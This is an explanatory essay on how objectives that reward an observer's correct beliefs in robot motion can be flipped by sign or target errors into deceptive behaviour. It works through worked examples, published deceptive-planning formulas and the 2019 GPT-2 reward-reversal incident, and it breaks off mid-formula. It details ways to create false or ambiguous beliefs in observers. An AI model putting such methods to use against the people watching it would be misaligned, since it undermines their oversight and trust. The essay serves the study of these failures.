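# How an objective that rewards correct beliefs in an observer can be reversed by a sign or target error

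## What it means to reward an agent for an observer's beliefs

Engineers who build robots to work beside people want those people to be able to predict what the robot will do. In a common test case, a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles on a table while a person watches and guesses which bottle it will take. A person who guesses early and correctly can pick up the other bottle and stay out of the way, so an engineer may program the arm to prefer movements that lead to early, correct guesses. The arm then has a belief objective, meaning an objective whose value depends on the probabilities an observer assigns after watching the agent. The observer can be a person or another program.

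In 2019 a coding bug reversed the reward in a language-model training run, and the model learned to write the kind of text its human raters scored lowest. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had already used the formula for clear robot motion to produce deceptive motion on purpose in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). These cases raise the question of how easily an objective that rewards correct beliefs in an observer could be reversed by accident.

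### The observer as a Bayesian

An agent that chooses movements by their effect on a human observer's guess has to predict that guess. It does so with an observer model, which is the agent's model of how the observer draws conclusions from what they see.

The usual observer model is Bayesian. It starts with a list of candidate goals, here the left and the right bottle, and a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the arm moves. It also needs a likelihood, which is how probable the movement so far would be if the arm were heading for a given goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the observer's updated probability for each goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals in roughly this way, using a model of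 rational planning to reason backwards from actions to goals. Their experiments supported the idea that people make these inferences approximately rationally, but tested it only with simplified stimuli.

The likelihood is the hard part. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects an efficient robot, so that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost grows. The likelihood of a partial path, given a goal, is then the share of all routes to that goal that begin with this partial path. Nobody can easily add up all routes, so they let the cheapest one stand in for the rest. In slightly simplified notation, the posterior is

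P(g | path so far) = P(g) · exp( V(S, g) − C − V(Q, g) ) ÷ Z

Here g is a candidate goal and P(g) is its prior. S is the point where the hand started and Q is the point where it is now. C is the cost of the path already taken from S to Q, V(Q, g) is the lowest possible cost of going from Q to the goal, and V(S, g) is the lowest possible cost of going from S to the goal. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent is therefore minus the size of the detour, so the larger the detour a movement would be on the way to a goal, the less likely the observer thinks that goal is.

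Suppose that cost is path length, as in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), and that both bottles are 10 units from the starting point. The hand has travelled 4 units, curving slightly to the right, and is now 6.5 units from the right bottle and 7.5 from the left. The full path would be 10.5 units to the right bottle or 11.5 to the left, which are detours of 0.5 and 1.5. The likelihoods are in the ratio exp(−0.5) to exp(−1.5), or about 0.61 to 0.22. If the observer began with even odds, the posterior for the right bottle is 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.22), or about 0.73.

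The same movement leaves observers with different beliefs if their priors differ. An observer who began three to one in favour of the left bottle ends at about 0.48 for the right one, and so still slightly favours the left. The scale of the costs also matters. If every cost is doubled, the first observer ends at 0.88 instead of 0.73. The bottles don't determine the prior or the scale, so an engineer has to choose both.

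### The legibility score

A posterior describes one moment. To grade a whole movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the posterior over time:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ (xi) is the entire path, G is the true goal, and t is the time since the start, which runs from 0 to the movement's duration, T. P(G | ξ up to t) is the posterior from the previous formula, computed from the part of the path the observer has seen by time t. The weight f(t) gives early moments more influence. A typical choice is f(t) = T − t, which falls from T at the start to zero as the hand arrives. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* still uses this weight. The integrals add up all the moments, and dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

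For a four-second reach, the score can be approximated as a weighted average of the observer's probability for the true bottle at the start of each second, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. A path that bends away from the wrong bottle might give probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.90 and 0.98, for a score of about 0.70. A straight path might give 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90, for a score of about 0.59. Both paths end at the same bottle, and their scores differ only because the observer could identify it sooner on the first path. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues note in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) that a score of 1 is possible only when there is just one candidate goal.

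Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts with a straight path and adjusts it step by step in whatever direction raises the score. The resulting path bulges away from the wrong bottle. This exaggeration comes from the optimization and isn't explicitly coded. It also makes the motion less predictable, since most people who already knew the goal would expect a straight reach. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legibility and predictability can conflict. In the words of the 2014 paper, legible motion does not match the observer's expectation but "manipulates it to convey intent". So even an objective that rewards correct beliefs works by departing from what the observer expects, and the same departures can serve an objective that rewards false beliefs.

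### Three parts that can fail separately

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, express legibility more generally as the similarity between two probability distributions: one that puts all the probability on the true goal, and one that the observer infers from the robot's actions. This form shows the three parts of a belief objective, which are a score (the measure of similarity), a target (the hypothesis whose probability the objective is meant to raise) and an observer model (the inference from actions to goals). Any of the three can be wrong even when the search converges and the arm moves smoothly and picks up the bottle it was sent for.

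Researchers have used different scores in the same setup. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a framework in which the agent's reward is the probability the observer assigns to the right goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), about robots that help a user steer, instead compares how likely an action would be under the target goal with how likely it would be under the closest rival goal. The result is positive when the action points to the target and negative when it is more typical of some other goal.

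A sign error occurs when a program minimizes a quantity that its designer meant to maximize, or the reverse. For example, an arm reaching for the right bottle takes the path along which the observer is least likely to infer that bottle. One reason to take this error seriously is that correct programs contain many deliberate sign changes. Yammanuru and colleagues want a high legibility score, but their optimizer minimizes its objective, so they put a minus sign in front of the whole expression. Without it, the optimizer would search for a low legibility score. The formula of Persiani and Hellström can be reversed in another way. It requires a measure of similarity, so a programmer who inserts a measure of distance, which is small when two distributions agree, reverses the objective.

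In a target error, the sign is right but the objective rewards the wrong belief. For example, an arm reaching for the right-hand bottle picks the path that best convinces the observer that it is reaching for the left-hand one. The left-hand bottle is then a decoy, a false goal that the agent's behaviour makes the observer believe in. The task can still succeed because the program uses the true goal twice. Persiani and Hellström first restrict the search to plans that achieve the true goal, then rank those plans by how clearly they indicate it. If the wrong goal is used only in the ranking, every plan still achieves the true goal, so a test that checks whether the robot fetched the correct bottle would pass.

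The right target depends on what the observer is supposed to learn. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot's motion conveys what it has inferred the user's goal to be. If the inference is wrong, legible motion still shows the user what the robot inferred, and the user has a chance to correct it. But when a reviewer is supposed to learn whether a piece of work is good, an objective that rewards the agent whenever the reviewer believes the work is good, even if it isn't, contains a target error.

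A reader can't detect either kind of error from the formula alone, because some designers want the reversed behaviour. The planner of Yammanuru and colleagues gives every observer a weight between −1 and +1, and is meant to inform observers with positive weights and mislead or avoid those with negative ones. A weight of −1 is a deliberate choice for an adversary but would be a sign error for a co-worker.

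The observer model can be wrong in several ways. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that engineers wrote the observer models in a number of earlier planners by hand, and a handwritten model can leave out things that matter to a real person. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier algorithms assumed an observer who sees everything, whereas people watch from one place. The assumed cost function can also be wrong. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected a two-armed robot called HERB to reach for a bottle, they got five different answers. One person expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. This was a small exploratory follow-up, but it casts doubt on the idea that a single cost function fits every observer.

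A wrong observer model can also let the computed score rise while the real observer becomes more confused. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals their score favours ever larger bulges in the path. They therefore capped the cost of the path at several levels and asked people to guess the goal of a moving dot. Legibility improved only up to a cap of 40. In a follow-up with 90 people, who had to answer at a fixed point in the middle of the movement, confidence and accuracy were lower at a cap of 320 than at 40. This is probably because the model allows only the goals on its list, while a person who sees a very odd path may conclude that the robot is broken or going somewhere else. The effect of such an error depends on how the person differs from the model, whereas a sign or target error gives the optimizer a definite wrong objective even when the observer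 model is perfect. A better observer model then makes the result worse, because the program predicts more accurately which movements will mislead.

### Three outcomes that "deception" blurs

Both errors may leave an observer without the truth, but there are several ways to be without it. With three bottles on the table, the posterior at some point in the reach might look like any row of this table:

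| State of the observer | True bottle | Second bottle | Third bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes a falsehood | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Has learned nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Has ruled out the truth without settling on anything else | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Dragan and colleagues define deceptive motion as motion that makes the observer believe that the robot is not heading for its actual goal. This definition covers an observer who believes a falsehood and one who has merely ruled out the truth, but not one who has learned nothing. Yet they also count ambiguous behaviour, which keeps the candidate goals equally likely, among their deceptive strategies. Yammanuru and colleagues borrow an older division of deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". An observer who has ruled out the truth does not clearly fit either category. This problem does not arise with only two bottles,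 because any probability taken from one goes to the other.

These differences matter when the observer wants to pick up a bottle that the robot does not want. An observer who has learned nothing may wait. One who firmly believes the robot is reaching for the second bottle will choose between the other two, and so may collide with the arm. An observer who has ruled out the robot's actual target will see that bottle as the safest choice and reach straight for it, despite having no firm false belief about where the robot is going.

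An observer has learned nothing if their posterior equals their prior. This means ending with equal probabilities only if they started with equal probabilities. A movement that lowers someone's confidence in the true bottle from 90% to 50% is ambiguous, but it changes their beliefs considerably.

We can't tell from a low legibility score which of these states the observer is in. Yammanuru and colleagues tested paths past a single hostile observer who could see only part of the scene. The straight path scored 0.440, and a path meant to suggest that the robot was heading for a decoy scored 0.266. A path that stayed out of sight scored 0, the lowest possible value, because the researchers set the probability of the true goal to zero when the observer sees nothing. A Bayesian observer who saw nothing would have kept the prior. By the score alone, the hidden path seems more misleading than the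 decoy path, which is presumably why they report separate measures for decoy and ambiguous paths.

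## What each change of sign or target produces: the mathematics

When there are only two bottles on the table, a sign error and a target error have the same effect, because lowering the probability of one bottle raises the probability of the other by the same amount. An arm that minimizes the probability of the right-hand bottle moves exactly like an arm that maximizes the probability of the left-hand one. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, this holds for whole paths as well as single moments, because the weighted averages for the two bottles add up to 1.

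Other scores can make the sign error and the target error produce different motions when they cover more than one moment. Suppose an engineer averages the logarithm of the probability over two moments. On a steady reach, the observer gives the true bottle a probability of 0.10 at both moments. On an uneven reach, the observer gives it 0.01 and then 0.50. An arm that maximizes the average log probability of the decoy chooses the steady reach, on which the observer gives the decoy a probability of 0.90 at both moments. An arm that minimizes the average log probability of the true bottle chooses the uneven reach, where that average is −2.65 instead of −2.30, because the 0.01 lowers the average more than the 0.50 raises it.

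With three or more goals, the two errors can lead to different behaviour even at a single moment.

### Five moves and three goals

Suppose a robot's goal is to fetch object A, and an observer thinks A, B and C are equally likely goals. The robot has five possible opening moves and can still fetch A after any of them, so the choice affects only what the observer believes. The left half of the table gives the likelihood of each move under each goal, and the right half gives the posteriors. Because the priors are equal, each posterior is a likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods in its row.

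| Move | If A | If B | If C | P(A) after the move | P(B) after the move | P(C) after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| s | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| b | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| c | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| w | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Moves a, b and c look like reaches for A, B and C respectively, while move s fits all three goals equally well. Move w is unusual whatever the robot wants, but a robot that wants A is one fifth as likely to make it as a robot that wants B or C. An observer who sees w nearly rules out A and considers B and C equally likely.

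A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the truth. The linear score is P(A), and the log score is the natural logarithm of P(A). The Brier score is the sum of squared errors, (1 − P(A))² + P(B)² + P(C)², so lower is better. The next table gives all three scores for each move, along with P(B), which the robot would maximize after a target error, and the entropy of the posterior. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the observer is sure of one goal and highest when all the goals are equally likely.

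| Quantity | a | s | b | c | w | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, P(A) | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | a | w |
| Log score, ln P(A) | −0.29 | −1.10 | −2.04 | −2.04 | −2.40 | a | w |
| Brier score (a penalty) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.24 | b or c | a |
| P(B) | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.45 | b | c |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.93 | s | b or c |

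With the right sign and target, all three scoring rules lead the robot to choose a. With a sign error, they lead to different choices. The linear and log scores depend only on P(A), so a robot that minimizes either of them chooses w, whatever the observer believes instead. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, since one large error adds more to a sum of squares than two medium ones. Choosing b instead of w lowers the term for A from 0.83 to 0.76 but raises the other two terms from 0.41 to 0.64 in total. A robot with a negated Brier score therefore gives the observer a firm false belief, and its score is the same whether that belief is in B or C.

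A robot with a target error maximizes P(B), so it always chooses b. A robot with both errors minimizes P(B), so it chooses c and leaves the observer 80% sure of C. If there were only two possible goals, the second error would have cancelled the first.

The last row concerns an engineer who wants clear motion and so rewards the robot for making the observer certain. This reward doesn't depend on what the observer becomes certain of. Even with the intended sign, the robot chooses b or c, because those moves leave the observer slightly more certain of B or C than a would of A. With the sign reversed, it chooses s, and the observer learns nothing.

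These choices depend on the probabilities in the table. If a robot whose goal is A made move b with probability 0.05 instead of 0.09, and move a correspondingly more often, P(A) after b would be 0.077. This is lower than P(A) after w, so a negated linear or log score would also lead to b. With the original table, a score that compares the true goal with its closest rival, like the one in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, leads to b or c when its sign is wrong. To work out what the observer came to believe, we therefore need to know the score and the available moves as well as the fact that the sign was reversed.

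### How far each negated score can go

A negated log score rewards the robot with −ln P(A), which grows without limit as P(A) approaches zero. Every tenfold fall in P(A) adds 2.30, so lowering it from 0.09 to 0.009 adds as much reward as lowering it from 0.90 to 0.09. Under the negated linear score, a robot that has already lowered P(A) to 0.09 can gain at most another 0.09. The negated Brier score reaches its maximum of 2 when the observer is completely sure of one false goal. The correctly signed log score severely penalizes a robot for leading the observer to rule out the truth, and the sign error turns that penalty into an equally large reward.

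The difference between linear and log scores matters when a planner weighs legibility against effort. Persiani and Hellström subtract a multiple of the plan's cost from its legibility. They found this necessary because the most legible plans in some test domains otherwise grew to three to six times the length of the lowest-cost plan. If a planner with a sign error in the legibility term deducts 0.01 per step, it would never accept more than 100 extra steps under a linear score, because it could gain at most 1. A log score sets no such general limit.

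The observer model may itself limit the negated log score. In the two-bottle example, the bottles are equally far from the starting point and 4 units apart, and the cost is path length. Wherever the hand goes, its distance to one bottle can exceed its distance to the other by at most 4 units. The observer's odds against the true bottle therefore never exceed e⁴ to 1, about 55 to 1, and the negated log score never exceeds about 4.02. The score is unbounded only if the observer model allows probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

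The negated log score is also easy to write by accident. Persiani and Hellström's definition uses a similarity, but their experiments use cross-entropy, which they describe as a distance. When one of the two distributions puts all its probability on the true goal, cross-entropy reduces to −ln P(A). Anyone who put it directly into the definition would be maximizing the negated log score. They don't explain how their program turned the distance into a similarity. Their main measure is the legibility of the chosen plan divided by that of the cheapest plan, and the averages range from 1 to about 3.1. A planner that maximized the raw cross-entropy would also produce ratios above 1, so these ratios don't show which sign the program used.

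A single minus sign has the same role in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025). Following earlier work by Miura and Zilberstein, Lepers and colleagues set the agent's reward to minus a distance between the observer's belief and the ideal belief, which puts probability 1 on the truth. The Brier score is the square of the Euclidean distance between the same two beliefs, so it ranks single moves in the same order. Without the minus sign, their agent would choose b or c in the five-move example. They have a similar reward for "explicable" behaviour, which is minus the probability that the observer thinks the agent is acting at random. Without that minus sign, the agent would try to make the observer think it was acting at random.

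### Reversing a formula written for deception

Reversal also works in the other direction. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, designed agents that mislead an observer about their destination. They wrote separate formulas for two kinds of deception and had the agent minimize whichever one the designer chose. The formula for exaggeration is

1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely false goal)

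and the formula for ambiguity adds up the differences in probability between all pairs of goals. In the original design these costs build up along a route, and a separate constraint makes the agent reach its true goal with the highest achievable probability. Applied to single moves from the table, they give these values:

| Cost | a | s | b | c | w | Lowest (as designed) | Highest (sign reversed) |
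|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.64 | b or c | a |
| Ambiguity | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 1.45 | s | b or c |

A sign error in the exaggeration formula produces an honest agent, at least for a single move. A sign error in the ambiguity formula makes an agent meant to reveal nothing create a firm false belief instead. With three goals, deception and clarity are not simple opposites, because reversing the sign of the linear score leads to w, while Savas and colleagues' exaggeration formula leads to b or c.

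### Mutual information and consistent lies

An engineer can also reward an agent for letting its moves depend on its goal, and some researchers have trained agents with a term of this kind. The usual measure is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing a move reduces uncertainty about the goal:

I(G; M) = Σ P(g) · P(m | g) · log₂( P(m | g) ÷ P(m) )

The sum runs over all goals g and moves m, and P(m) is the probability of move m when the goal is unknown. If a robot behaves as the five-move table predicts, whichever object is its goal, the mutual information is 0.46 bits. The maximum with three equally likely goals is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

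Now swap the labels. When the robot wants A it behaves as the table predicts for B, when it wants B it behaves as predicted for C, and when it wants C it behaves as predicted for A. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the mutual information is still 0.46 bits. But an observer who goes on using the old table is now usually wrong. The probability that this observer gives to the true goal, averaged over goals and moves, falls from 0.56 to 0.22, which is worse than the 0.33 of someone who ignores the robot altogether. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a truthful robot from one that lies consistently. (With unequal priors, a swap can change the amount of information, but the amount still doesn't tell us whether an observer with the old table is right.)

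The formula does not distinguish the swapped moves from the original ones because it has no model of the observer. It uses only the robot's actual behaviour, so it measures what someone who already knew how this robot behaves could learn. Such a person could decode the swapped moves as easily as the original ones. The swapped moves mislead only observers who keep the old interpretation, and they may abandon it once they notice that the robot is misleading them.

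Mutual information between the robot's goal and its behavior can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero when the robot behaves the same way whatever it wants. A robot that minimizes it therefore reveals nothing about its goal, but it can still mislead an observer. If the robot always makes move a, the mutual information is zero, yet an observer using the old table always becomes 75% sure that the robot wants A, even when it wants B or C.

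### Plans that leave several goals open

Some planners don't use probabilities. Their observer keeps a list of possible goals and crosses one off only when the observations rule it out. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) define clear and obscure plans for such an observer. Both kinds of plan achieve the true goal, but a *j-legible* plan leaves at most j goals on the list at the end, while a *k-ambiguous* plan leaves at least k. They call the two cases exactly opposite and use one search procedure for both, changing the test that a finished plan must pass and the heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides the search. They say the procedure explores all the possibilities and the test guarantees a correct result. A mistake in the heuristic alone should therefore only slow the search, while a reversed inequality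 in the test changes which plans it accepts.

The effect of the reversed inequality depends on j. When j = 2, "at most two goals" becomes "at least two goals", so the planner has to leave the observer in doubt. When j = 1, the condition becomes "at least one goal", which every plan satisfies, so the planner returns the first plan it finds.

The observer doesn't rule out the truth in either case. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, explain why for an observer who ends with only one possible goal. The observer's initial list of possible situations includes the real one, and everything the observer sees is compatible with what really happened. The real situation therefore survives every update, and so does the true goal. The same argument applies when several goals remain. A reversed inequality can hide the truth among other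 possibilities, as move s does, but it can't produce the equivalent of b or w. This guarantee holds only if the observer has a correct model of the sensors and crosses off only what is impossible, so a person who also dismisses what seems unlikely may rule out the truth.

The counting rule also gives programmers little opportunity to make a target error in the belief part of the objective, because it limits how many goals stay on the list but does not specify which one. If a programmer enters the wrong goal as the true one, the robot carries out the wrong task, which an ordinary test would reveal.

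The 2019 paper describes a friend and an adversary watching the same truck. Two packages start at factory 1 and two at factory 2 (A and B in the paper), and the truck has to deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. The friend can tell which factory a package came from, but the adversary can't tell the packages apart. If the truck delivers both packages from factory 1, the friend knows the pair, while the adversary still has six possibilities. If it delivers one from each factory, the friend is left with four.

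Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by subtracting the friend's number of possible goals from the adversary's, then dividing by the total number of goals minus one. Delivering both packages from factory 1 scores (6 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1, the best possible value, and delivering one from each factory scores (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4. A planner with the sign reversed would choose one from each factory, which leaves the friend unsure without helping the adversary. Swapping the friend and the adversary in the code would have the same effect, because it also reverses the subtraction.

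The earlier paper, by Kulkarni and colleagues, also contains a reversed inequality. It gives the range of k as 1 ≥ k ≥ n, where n is the number of goals, and gives the same range for j. No number satisfies this when there is more than one goal. The 2019 paper states the inequalities correctly. The error is harmless because the intended meaning is obvious.

Kulkarni and Kambhampati later wrote a book with Sreedharan, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), about robots that reason about what people expect of them. The book concentrates on cooperation but points out that the same models of a person's beliefs can be used for obfuscation and deception. Both uses therefore share the component that takes the most work to build, the model of the person's beliefs.

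### A sign error inside the observer model

The errors so far have been in the score, but the observer model also contains a sign that can be wrong. Savas and colleagues use the same kind of exponential rule as Dragan and Srinivasa, exp(−cost/α), where α describes how inefficient the observer expects the agent to be. Lepers and colleagues instead use exp(value/τ), where a high value is good and τ has a similar role to α. Both formulas are correct, but replacing the values in the second with costs, without changing the sign, gives exp(+cost/τ). The program then models people as expecting the robot to take the longest route.

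In the bottle example from the previous section, the program would then estimate that the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.73.

In the five-move example, this error replaces each likelihood with its reciprocal, rescaled so that the five likelihoods again add up to 1. For goal A, the reciprocals are 1.67, 5, 11.1, 11.1 and 50, which add up to 78.9, so the program gives w a likelihood of 50 ÷ 78.9, or 0.63. The likelihood of w is 0.21 for B and 0.21 for C. The program therefore predicts that an observer who sees w will give A a probability of 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.21 + 0.21), or 0.60.

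| P(A) after each move | a | s | b | c | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct observer model | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Reversed observer model | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

A robot with a correct objective now chooses w. Its program gives the observer's confidence in A as 60%, but the real observer has almost ruled A out.

If the score also has a sign error, the robot minimizes P(A) in the reversed model and chooses a, whether the score is linear, log or Brier. The two errors cancel, so the observer correctly concludes that the robot's goal is A. If someone later finds and corrects only one of the errors, the robot will mislead the observer, even though the correction itself is right.

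Not every pair of errors cancels. A robot with the reversed observer model and B as its target chooses c because, under that model, c would make the observer 70% sure of B. The real observer instead becomes 80% sure of C, which is neither the truth nor the decoy.

The strength of all these effects depends on α. Savas and colleagues note that an observer who expects no efficiency finds every goal equally likely whatever the agent does, so the agent can't mislead them. In the example, every move becomes like s, and the sign no longer matters. A reversed objective does more harm to an observer who draws strong conclusions from small detours.

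### Why behaviour alone can't reveal paired errors

The cancelling errors are related to a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer who knew exactly how a person behaves could work out what the person wants. They model the person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. They then define an anti-planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Given −R, the anti-planner does what p would do with −(−R), which is R. The anti-planner given −R therefore behaves exactly as the planner does given R in every situation, and more observation can't separate them.

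Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward pair. Turning one pair into the other takes only two negations, so in any reasonable programming language the two descriptions are about equally long. Some absurd pairs are even simpler, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, combined with a reward of zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", such as a view about which mistakes people tend to make, which can't come from observation alone. They concede that the argument depends on the choice of language, because someone could design one in which the preferred pair has a very short description.

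Double negation is ordinary practice in robotics. Yammanuru and colleagues negate a legibility score and give it to a minimizer. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this minimizer is an anti-planner with reward −R. The design is good, and someone who watched only the robot couldn't tell it from a maximizer with reward R.

The result applies to someone who sees only a robot's behaviour. The engineers who built the robot can also read its program and replace one part at a time. If they give the robot with two cancelling errors a correct observer model, it switches from a to w, which reveals the other error.

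### A small change in the code and a large one in effect

A program that rewards legibility and one that punishes it may differ by a single character, but how far apart their reward functions are depends on how we measure distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that the obvious method, comparing reward values directly, fails. If all the rewards are tiny, R and −R are almost equal, yet they rank all possible ways of behaving in opposite order (unless R is constant).

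Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC that avoids this problem. It first removes *potential shaping*, which consists of extra rewards that guide an agent along the way without changing which behaviour is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two remaining reward functions over a chosen range of situations and converts it into a distance:

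EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 )

Two reward functions that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. For R and −R, the correlation is −1, because removing the shaping from −R gives the negative of the result for R, so the distance is √(2 ÷ 2) = 1, the largest possible value.

For comparison, Gleave and colleagues report a distance of 0.27 between two rewards for an agent crossing a small grid. The two rewards favour the same route when the agent moves reliably, but different routes when it may slip. In a maze experiment, the distance between one learned reward and the true reward was about 0.57 under random exploration. Agents trained on the learned reward scored −27.3 on average, while agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

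EPIC can apply to belief objectives, although it was not made for them, because Lepers and colleagues turn such problems into ordinary decision problems by treating the observer's belief as part of the situation. In the five-move example, with all moves weighted equally, the EPIC distance between rewarding P(A) and rewarding P(B) is 0.86. By this measure, a target error is slightly less extreme than a sign error, although it produces a much firmer false belief.

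A sign condition is easy to omit, even in work on these measures. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance stays the same when either reward is multiplied by a positive number. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) restates the result for any real number. The distance between R and −R would then be 0, but the formula gives 1.

A distance of 1 also doesn't measure the harm done. Gleave and colleagues show that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, but that no distance guarantees a loss in every environment. The sign of a robot's reward makes no difference if its actions don't affect what happens. The sign of a belief objective likewise makes no difference if only one path leads to the bottle. Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC's guarantees as too weak and propose measures that take the environment into account. These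 measures give a lower limit on the worst-case loss, but they don't predict what a particular robot will do.

Neither kind of distance measures how likely the error is. A one-character mistake can reverse an objective, but it can also stop a program from running, which programmers notice immediately. Some reversals would be almost as obvious. In the framework of Lepers and colleagues, every step before the end normally carries a penalty, so the agent has a reason to finish. Without the minus sign, every step would bring a reward, and the agent would do best never to finish. Savas and colleagues find their agent's behaviour with linear programming, a standard optimization method. If the agent can move in circles, reversing the sign of their objective leaves the problem without a finite solution, which the software would normally report.

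Other reversals would be much harder to notice. Dragan and Srinivasa divide their score by the total weight, so a robot gains nothing by taking longer. Persiani and Hellström average over the steps of a plan and consider only plans that achieve the goal. In both designs, a robot with the wrong sign would still finish its task on time, and only its observers would be worse off. The probability of such an error therefore depends on how many signs a programmer has to get right and whether anyone checks what observers believe.

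## Documented cases of reversed rewards in training

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a coding error that reversed the reward while a team at OpenAI was training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people would like. The reward depended on which text people would choose, not on what they came to believe, so it was not a belief objective. It combined a prediction of human judgments with a second term that kept the output normal, and the outcome depended on the signs of both.

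### What happened in the run

The researchers gave GPT-2 excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Freelancers working for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives higher rewards to continuations people are more likely to prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 more likely to write continuations with high rewards.

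The researchers also told the raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive.

The bug came from a refactor, which reorganizes code and should leave its behaviour unchanged. With the reward reversed, GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

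Ziegler and colleagues attribute the explicit text to their instruction to raters about such text. The raters' inconsistency about mood probably also contributed to the model producing explicit text rather than gloomy text, which might have been the opposite of happy text. Two raters who saw the same four continuations picked the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rule about explicit text required less judgment, so it probably gave the reward model a clearer signal.

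Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let a rater end the run. This implies that raters were reading the model's output during training. In some of their experiments, the researchers collected raters' choices throughout the run and retrained the reward model on them. According to OpenAI's post about the same work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a choice typically came back about 30 minutes after the model produced the text.

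Raters could not report a problem through their answers. The system sent out four continuations and received a number from 0 to 3 identifying the chosen one, so four explicit continuations produced the same kind of answer as four harmless ones. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The reversed run may have used that version, since Ziegler and colleagues mention "very low ratings" when they describe the bug. If so, anyone who checked the average rating would have seen the problem.

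Careful rating may even have made the result worse. Writer, who posted a video script about the incident on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that each low rating trained the reward model to better detect what people disliked, which led the reversed program to produce more of it.

Ziegler and colleagues don't identify the faulty line of code or give the run's date or length, and their appendix of sample texts includes none from that run. They don't name the task either, but it was probably the happy-text task, since they say the model optimized for negative sentiment.

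### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training examples. Without another constraint on training, the language model can find strange strings that score very highly. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the raters with a program that estimated how likely a product review was to be positive. GPT-2 learned to write strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the program gave a 99.97% probability of being positive.

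The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with. For a continuation y, the total reward is

R(y) = r(y) − β · ln( π(y) ÷ ρ(y) )

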